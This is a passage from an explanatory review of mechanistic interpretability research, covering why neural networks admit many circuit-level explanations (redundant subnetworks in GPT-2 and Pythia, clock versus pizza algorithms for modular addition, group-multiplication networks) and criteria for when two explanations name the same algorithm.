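### Two paths to the same output

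*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a much smaller example of redundancy. A network copies its input *x*, which is 0 or 1, into two units, *A* and *B*. Its output is *A* OR *B*, which always equals *x*. The output still equals *x* if we remove one unit by setting it to 0, so a subnetwork can keep *A*, *B* or both.

| | Full network | Only *A* | Only *B* | Both units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
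| Nothing forced | *x* | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| *A* forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | *x* | 1 |
| *A* forced to 0 | *x* | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| *B* forced to 1 | 1 | *x* | 1 | 1 |
| *B* forced to 0 | *x* | *x* | 0 | *x* |

All three subnetworks match the full network's ordinary outputs. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between *A* and *B*. No rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Choosing the smallest also excludes the subnetwork with both units, which is the only one that matches the full network in every row.

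Forcing one unit at a time gives a unique answer. If we force *A* to 0, the full network still outputs *x* because *B* carries it, but the subnetwork with only *A* outputs 0. The subnetwork with only *B* fails in the same way when we force *B* to 0. So redundancy needn't lead to underdetermination. The one correct description of this network is that it has two paths and either is enough. Rival explanations appear only because we test whether a subnetwork is sufficient.

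The paper calls this situation *overdetermination* and distinguishes it from *underspecification*, in which many explanations fit because the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation. The main remedy for overdetermination is to use more interventions, and the main remedy for underspecification is to limit which explanations are allowed. As long as some candidate answers every question correctly, adding a question can reduce the number of perfect candidates but not increase it.

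The example is easy because we know where the two paths are. In a large network, a path may carry the answer only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate it from the others. Also, not every kind of intervention is enough, since all 159 mappings in the XOR network passed every interchange intervention.

### Two subnetworks of GPT-2

Researchers can't list every subnetwork of a language model, but they can look for several that work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for them in GPT-2, using the name task, in which the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They divided the model into blocks of neurons and *attention heads*, which move information between words. These parts had about 32,500 connections among them. They trained an on/off switch for each connection without changing the model's weights.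 After finding one subnetwork, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy by itself | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in ordinary use.

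The last row of the table makes this less clear. When A is removed, the model's accuracy falls to about chance, even though B lies almost entirely outside A. If B were a complete alternative, we might expect the model to work without A. But removing A also removes the 96 connections it shares with B, and it leaves on thousands of others that were off when B worked by itself. Either the shared connections are very important or the others interfere.

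Further searches suggest that a few shared connections matter a great deal. Across 20 subnetworks, 7,382 connections appeared at least once, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But with only those 11 connections, the network chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them, it did so 86.7% of the time. The three form a chain from the input through the first block of neurons and one attention head to the output.

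Removing any one of these three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is real redundancy, because the model can make up for losing one connection but not two. Damaging one part at a time, the practice Fakhar and Hilgetag criticized, would miss this redundancy.

With all three connections banned, the search no longer found a good subnetwork for the whole task, but it still found one for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different subnetworks. These subnetworks cover different inputs, so they aren't rival explanations.

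Some of the multiplicity also comes from requiring subnetworks to match too little of the model's behavior. With another search method, the least similar pair of subnetworks shared 6% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater agreement to connections that the task itself doesn't need. But if we want to know how this particular model works, it makes sense to require subnetworks to reproduce more of its behavior.

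They also give a mathematical reason to expect many subnetworks. The model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections. There are so many possible sets of connections that some are bound to have nearly the same sum, and small differences don't matter if the right name has a clear lead. But two sets having similar sums shows only that both are sufficient, not that the model uses either one as a separate mechanism.

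### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding different subnetworks for different inputs means that a model has a separate mechanism for each. They used a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The researchers ran the automated method by Conmy and colleagues three times for each of these five word sets on each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 subnetworks.

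On average, two subnetworks from the same band shared 39% to 80% of their connections, depending on the model. For subnetworks from different bands, the overlap was only 1 to 3 percentage points lower. Repeating the search with new words from the same band therefore changed the resulting subnetwork much more than word frequency did.

The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to the core that all the subnetworks shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas connections that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1–2% of these single-band connections appeared in all three runs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the subnetworks' accuracy. Interchange interventions also showed that the model's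 internal activations were interchangeable between bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that there is one computation and that the search returns one of many equivalent subnetworks. If several connections could perform the same function, a small difference in the data can decide which one the search keeps. The search therefore makes redundancy in the network look like a difference in mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. They didn't look for differences at particular word positions or within a component.

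Many studies select connections but then test a subnetwork with all the outgoing connections of every component it includes. This shortcut hides the problem, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### The analyst's settings

Two competent analysts can also choose different settings for the same search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings at once for the name task in GPT-2 small and got many different subnetworks. No search method was consistently more stable than the others.

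Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices would change a written explanation, such as one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Using the same model and task throughout, Mahale combined published options for steps such as scoring connections, replacing the removed ones and measuring success. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a subnetwork. A fixed rule turned each subnetwork into a statement about which layers were most involved and how many components took part.

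Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behavior came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in subnetwork size. But when Mahale compared only subnetworks with the same number of connections, and considered only the layers in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random subnetworks was 38%, so the searches agreed more often than chance, but not often enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

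Mahale argues that these subnetworks, unlike those in the copying task, aren't interchangeable, because interchangeable subnetworks should succeed and fail on the same examples. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third of the subnetworks had just 10 connections, and the smallest ones were right only about half the time. These are bad explanations that a stricter test would have excluded, but they can't fully account for the low agreement. Even among large subnetworks that were right 95% of the time, agreement stayed close to chance, because the few mistakes they made were mostly on different examples.

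### How many neurons does it take?

In Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of only 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

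One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

| Model | Questions where the full group changes the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each do so | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* |
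| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 |

Groups of 12 random neurons never changed an answer. Two subsets with no neurons in common can each change an answer because the neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer changes once their total exceeds the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. This is a simpler explanation than two redundant mechanisms. Suppose four neurons each reduce the lead by 2. If the lead is 3, any two of them are enough, so the four form two separate pairs that both work. If the lead is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap.

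The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's answer had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results. Here, the number of explanations depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

In another experiment, the usual test of setting neurons to zero gave a misleading result. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it name capital cities. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no evidence that they carried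 information about any particular capital.

### Certified subnetworks

If subnetworks change whenever the examples do, one response is to keep only the parts that turn up reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to do this that works with any search method:

1. Take the examples that define a behavior and randomly delete most of them.
2. Run the search on those that remain, and record which components it selects.
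3. Repeat this many times.
4. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold *τ*, exclude it if the share is below 1 − *τ*, and otherwise make no decision about it.

If each example has probability *p* of deletion, the decisions on included and excluded components hold for up to

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*

changes to the examples, rounded down. A change can be an addition, a removal or a replacement. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *τ* is 0.95, which gives *r* = 5. Replacing five examples can affect a run only if the run keeps at least one of them, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A component with 95% of the votes would therefore keep at least 54%, which is still a majority. (The true shares are unknown, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.)

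Anani and colleagues tested the method on image models and GPT-2. The certified subnetworks were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. In the subnetwork for "African crocodile", the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. The ordinary search had probably included those bird neurons because of the particular photographs it used.

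This deals with instability caused by the choice of examples, which is a weakness in the test, but not with redundancy, because the guarantee applies to one search method at a time. In the network with two paths, a search that always breaks ties in favor of *A* would return *A* for every set of examples, and the method would certify it. The method would also certify *B* if the search always favored *B*. If the search broke ties at random, *A* and *B* would each get about half the votes, and the certified subnetwork would contain neither.

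## When do two descriptions name different algorithms?

To count a network's explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. In the counts for XOR networks, two explanations were considered different even if they differed only in which units ran the algorithm. Researchers have argued about a harder case, small networks that learn *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

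### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores each of the 59 possible answers. Many networks placed the numbers at equal steps around a circle, but they seemed to use it in two ways. In the *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds the two angles. In the *pizza* algorithm, it averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

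On a 12-hour circle, where each hour is 30°, the two algorithms work like this.

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza: direction doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.26 from the center, at 15° | 30° |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.97 from the center, at 195° | 390°, the same as 30° |
| 2 + 8 | 60° and 240° | 300° | at the center | no direction |

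The first two sums both give 30°, or 1 o'clock. Their midpoints are on the same line through the center, on opposite sides of it. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, like deciding which slice of a pizza a topping is on.

In the third sum, the points for 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint for 3 and 9 is also the center, although 2 + 8 is 10 and 3 + 9 is 0, so the pizza algorithm can't get the answer from the midpoint alone. When the circle has 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints so close to the center that a small error can change the answer. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

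The algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. A transformer can multiply using *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight each input gets. Averaging needs no multiplication, and ordinary ReLU units can roughly double an angle, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every input through the ReLU layer, but did not explain how the layer does it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, later found that many units contribute to the doubling. Each unit responds to the two inputs with its own shift in angle, and the weighted sum of their activations approximates an integral whose value is the doubled angle.

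The clock and pizza algorithms differ by more than a recoding, because a one-to-one change of encoding can't turn two states into one. After adding the angles, the clock is in the same state for 10 + 3 and 6 + 7, while the pizza has a different midpoint for each pair.

### Telling them apart

If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, the clock gives answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

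and the pizza gives it

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. On the 12-hour circle, the pizza algorithm scores the right answer to 6 + 7 0.13 higher than the next-best answer, but the margin for 10 + 3 is only 0.03.

Zhong and colleagues based two tests on these formulas. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to *a*'s position and to *b*'s position affect the scores in the same way. The two effects should match under the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the positions, but generally not under the clock, where the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation among all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on the difference,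 as it does in the pizza formula.

They compared a network whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight with one that could learn its attention.

| | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the first network used the pizza algorithm and the second used the clock. In the first network, with one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. As the strength of attention gradually increased across many networks, the results changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with some possible hybrids in between. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the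 paper doesn't explain in detail.

Calculating distance irrelevance requires only a network's scores, not access to its internals. The two networks compute the same function if only the top-scoring answer counts as the output, since both are always right, but different functions if the scores count. Zhong and colleagues also define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores instead of its exact steps, because several different calculations produce that pattern.

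### One scheme or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

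Each circle narrows down the answer even when the modulus is a prime like 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. A unit responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their measurements on clock, pizza and simpler networks fit this prediction well.

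They compare their scheme to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue, and they accept that the lower-level steps can be very different. This is a reasonable way to use the word "algorithm", and the prediction shows that the shared description has content. But the description leaves out how a network combines *a* and *b* on each circle, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

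In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on the earlier paper, go further and argue that the two kinds of network are nearly the same at the lower level too, and that the clock doesn't arise naturally in training. They grouped the units that use the same circle and looked at the inputs to those units. In both networks that Zhong and colleagues published, over 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, where the inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. Both networks also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together.

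They support this with a theorem that says the first layer must form either a disc or a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of *a* and *b* separate. The theorem assumes that the input to each unit is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The clock needs products of the two waves, so this assumption already excludes it. The evidence against the clock therefore depends on how well real units fit the assumption, and the fit isn't perfect. In networks with learned attention, some units also have a term that depends on *a* + *b*, as the clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say these networks use attention as a weak non-linearity.

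Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the two earlier tests on many networks, using every combination of inputs and answer. Neither test always separated fixed attention from learned attention. The statistical distance between the two groups' results was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Networks that formed a torus were about 1.1 or more away from both groups on each test. The researchers conclude that the fixed and learned attention groups are very close under all the measures, although they label the gap of 0.78 a "very strong difference".

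These results are compatible. The discs come from activations on ordinary inputs, whereas gradient symmetricity measures the effect of moving a number off its usual position. Networks can have similar activations on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to an intervention.

### Multiplying rearrangements

A similar dispute concerns networks that receive two rearrangements of five items and have to identify the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 such rearrangements, and combining any two gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a *group* and call combining two of its elements *multiplication*.

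Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices (grids of numbers):

1. It converts each of the two rearrangements into a matrix.
2. It multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
3. For each possible answer, it multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes the answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer gets the highest total.

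In the simplest version, a rearrangement's matrix has a 1 for each item, marking where that item goes, and 0s elsewhere. The total in the third step is then the number of items that the possible answer puts in the right place. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the total is twice the clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in detail and found that two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. Networks from different training runs used different kinds of matrix from the available set. Whether two such networks run the same algorithm depends on whether the kind of matrix counts as part of the algorithm.

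In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network using *cosets*, which are sets of group elements. In their account, as summarized in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the network finds the answer by ruling out the others. For example, one coset contains the 24 rearrangements that put item 2 in place 4. A unit assigned to this coset is inactive if the result belongs to it. Otherwise, the unit can become active and lower the scores of all 24 rearrangements relative to the other answers.

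With three items, we can work through idealized versions of both accounts by hand. Suppose the correct result puts item 1 in place 2, item 2 in place 3 and item 3 in place 1.

| Possible answer: places of items 1, 2 and 3 | Items in the right place | Coset checks that rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to 3, so both methods rank the answers in the same order. But their intermediate steps differ. The first calculates a matrix for the result, while the second makes many separate checks and never assembles the result.

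Wu and colleagues found that the real networks had structure that neither account had described. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. For five items, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. The weights into such a unit are a combination of the entries of one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neither property implies the other, but any weights with both have this form.

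The new account also explains the earlier finding that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The first kind needs only five vectors, and so at least 25 units, while the second needs ten vectors and at least 100 units.

### How much accuracy can an explanation prove?

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would prove it without any explanation. An explanation should provide a shortcut:

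1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right for all of them.

A false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy. It gives an idealized network unlike the real one, so the limit in the third step is large and few pairs pass.

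Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five items. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that all were essentially perfect. A proof based on cosets couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The matrix account treats the multiplication step as a black box, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either. Their combined account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for most of the others.

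On inspection, many of the networks that failed really did differ from the explanation. Some lacked units for certain pairs of vectors, for example. The 55 networks without a known difference had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The researchers could therefore use the test to find the networks they didn't yet understand.

Interventions were less informative. Stander and colleagues used them to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account couldn't fit and got results in the same direction.

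A poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever turns an informal account into a proof may make assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary. The coset account, for example, scored zero even though it is partly true of all these networks. A good guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is accurate, but not that it is the only accurate one. If we swapped the labels 0 and 1 throughout an explanation of an adder, we could translate the proof line by line and get the same guarantee.

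### Bisimulation

We could also define sameness formally and apply the definition to any two descriptions. *Bisimulation*, a standard from computer science, compares machines that move from state to state. Two machines are *bisimilar* if we can match their states so that matched states have the same output and, whenever one machine moves from a matched state on some input, the other can move to a matching state on the same input. A state can have more than one match. For example, a two-state machine that records whether a button has been pressed an even number of times is bisimilar to a four-state machine that counts presses from zero to three, returns to zero on the next press, and shows only whether the count is even.

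The philosopher Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2001 that implementation should be based on bisimulation instead of a one-to-one match between physical and computational states. Under this proposal, a device with redundant states could still implement a simpler machine.

Under this standard, the two readings of the circuit with two middle wires are the same. The wire-by-wire reading uses *d*1 and *d*2, and the comparison reading uses *B*1 (equal to *d*1) and *B*2 (1 when the wires agree). Each pair of values in one reading matches exactly one pair in the other, and the outputs are the same. Any other one-to-one recoding, including a random scramble of eight wires, also counts as the same for this reason.

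Bisimulation is very permissive when only outputs are visible. Deterministic machines are bisimilar whenever they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, so the clock and pizza networks would be bisimilar if we looked only at their top answers. If we also treat the internal values as visible, even the two-wire readings differ, because two wires at 0 stand for 0, 0 on one reading and 0, 1 on the other. We therefore have to decide which parts of a machine's state to treat as visible before we can use bisimulation.

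### The same set of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They call this *interpretive equivalence*. The definition compares whole sets of networks, so it allows a single network to have many explanations.

Whether two descriptions name different algorithms depends on which alignment maps we allow. If each variable must have its own wires, as Chalmers required, the two-wire readings aren't equivalent, because the original circuit implements only the wire-by-wire one. If a map may combine wires, that circuit can implement both. With no limit on the maps, the difference between algorithms almost disappears, as Sun and Toneva note, citing the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

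Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a test called *congruity*. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. Then they apply the best linear conversion and check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its original or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variants should not be consistently closer to either one. A score near 1 means the test can't distinguish the networks.

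One test used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different subnetworks in the two families.

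Researchers can use the test to compare networks whose algorithms nobody knows, but not to choose between two readings of one circuit, because a network is always congruent with itself. To make the variants, they also need to know which parts of the network are irrelevant, and different searches can lead them to different conclusions about that.

### Recoding within a block

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study *blocks*, groups of coordinates that together carry one variable. Methods with *block identifiability* can recover each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it. Zaghw and colleagues asked which recodings are safe, meaning that each variable still has its own block and setting a variable still means setting its block to fixed values.

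A recoding provably preserves every possible explanation built on the blocks only if it does no more than two things. It may recode the values inside each block in any one-to-one way, and then move coordinates around, as long as we keep track of which block each came from.

If each wire is a block, swapping its 0 and 1 is safe, so the inverted adder counts as the same algorithm. The two-wire translation isn't safe, because *B*2 mixes the blocks. Suppose we set *d*1 to 0 and leave *d*2 unchanged.

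| *d*1, *d*2 before | *B*1, *B*2 before | *d*1, *d*2 after | *B*1, *B*2 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

On the wire-by-wire reading, we performed the same operation in both rows. On the comparison reading, we set *B*2 to 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, so the operation no longer sets variables to fixed values. Zaghw and colleagues use an almost identical example with XOR.

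If both wires form a single block, the translation is safe. But then only the joint state of the wires has a settled meaning, and the standard doesn't determine whether the circuit's variables are *d*1 and *d*2 or *B*1 and *B*2. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so someone must choose them in another way.

A recoding outside the safe class can also preserve a particular explanation. Suppose the first block has bits *x*1 and *x*2, and the explanation uses only their XOR. Flipping both bits whenever some bit in another block is 1 mixes the blocks but leaves the XOR unchanged, because the two flips cancel.

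### Does the difference matter in practice?

An engineer might not care which of two explanations is right if both predict what a network will do and help to control it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a recent movement called *pragmatic interpretability*, which favors working toward measurable goals over "using model internals to understand or explain behaviour". Philosophers of science have long defended similar views.

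This position is convincing for exact recodings. For both the inverted adder and the two-wire circuit, the two readings predict the same voltages after any intervention, once we translate the intervention from one reading to the other. So choosing the wrong reading, if there is one, would never lead to a wrong prediction about the hardware.

Most rival explanations aren't exact recodings. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on one set of tests often doesn't carry over to another. A probe may detect a property accurately, yet steering the model along the same direction may not reliably change its behavior. Removing a subnetwork may suppress a behavior on the test examples but not on others. They argue that a researcher should state exactly what a claim is about, which interventions it covers, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence.

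If some activations in a model correlate with its refusal of harmful requests, we can detect refusal from them. If changing them makes the model refuse more often, we can conclude that they affect refusal under the conditions we tested. We can't conclude from either result what change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it had answered. We would need to know what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention, which is usually impossible to check directly.

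They also compare explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. The clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues compared are a real case, since both do modular addition perfectly. When the researchers kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the inputs. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Someone who planned to compress these networks would need to know which was which, and couldn't find out by testing ordinary sums.

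Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence can at best narrow the possible explanations to a set that the available tests can't separate. A pragmatist could accept that and still doubt that formal guarantees are worth the effort, since steering has made models refuse without such guarantees. Joshi and colleagues reply that a guarantee can reduce the number of experiments needed later, because it specifies the conditions under which a result will hold. But the data must meet those conditions. If the sentiment and topic of the texts always change together, the method they describe can't separate the two, and a direction labeled "sentiment" may fail on a text where only the topic changes.
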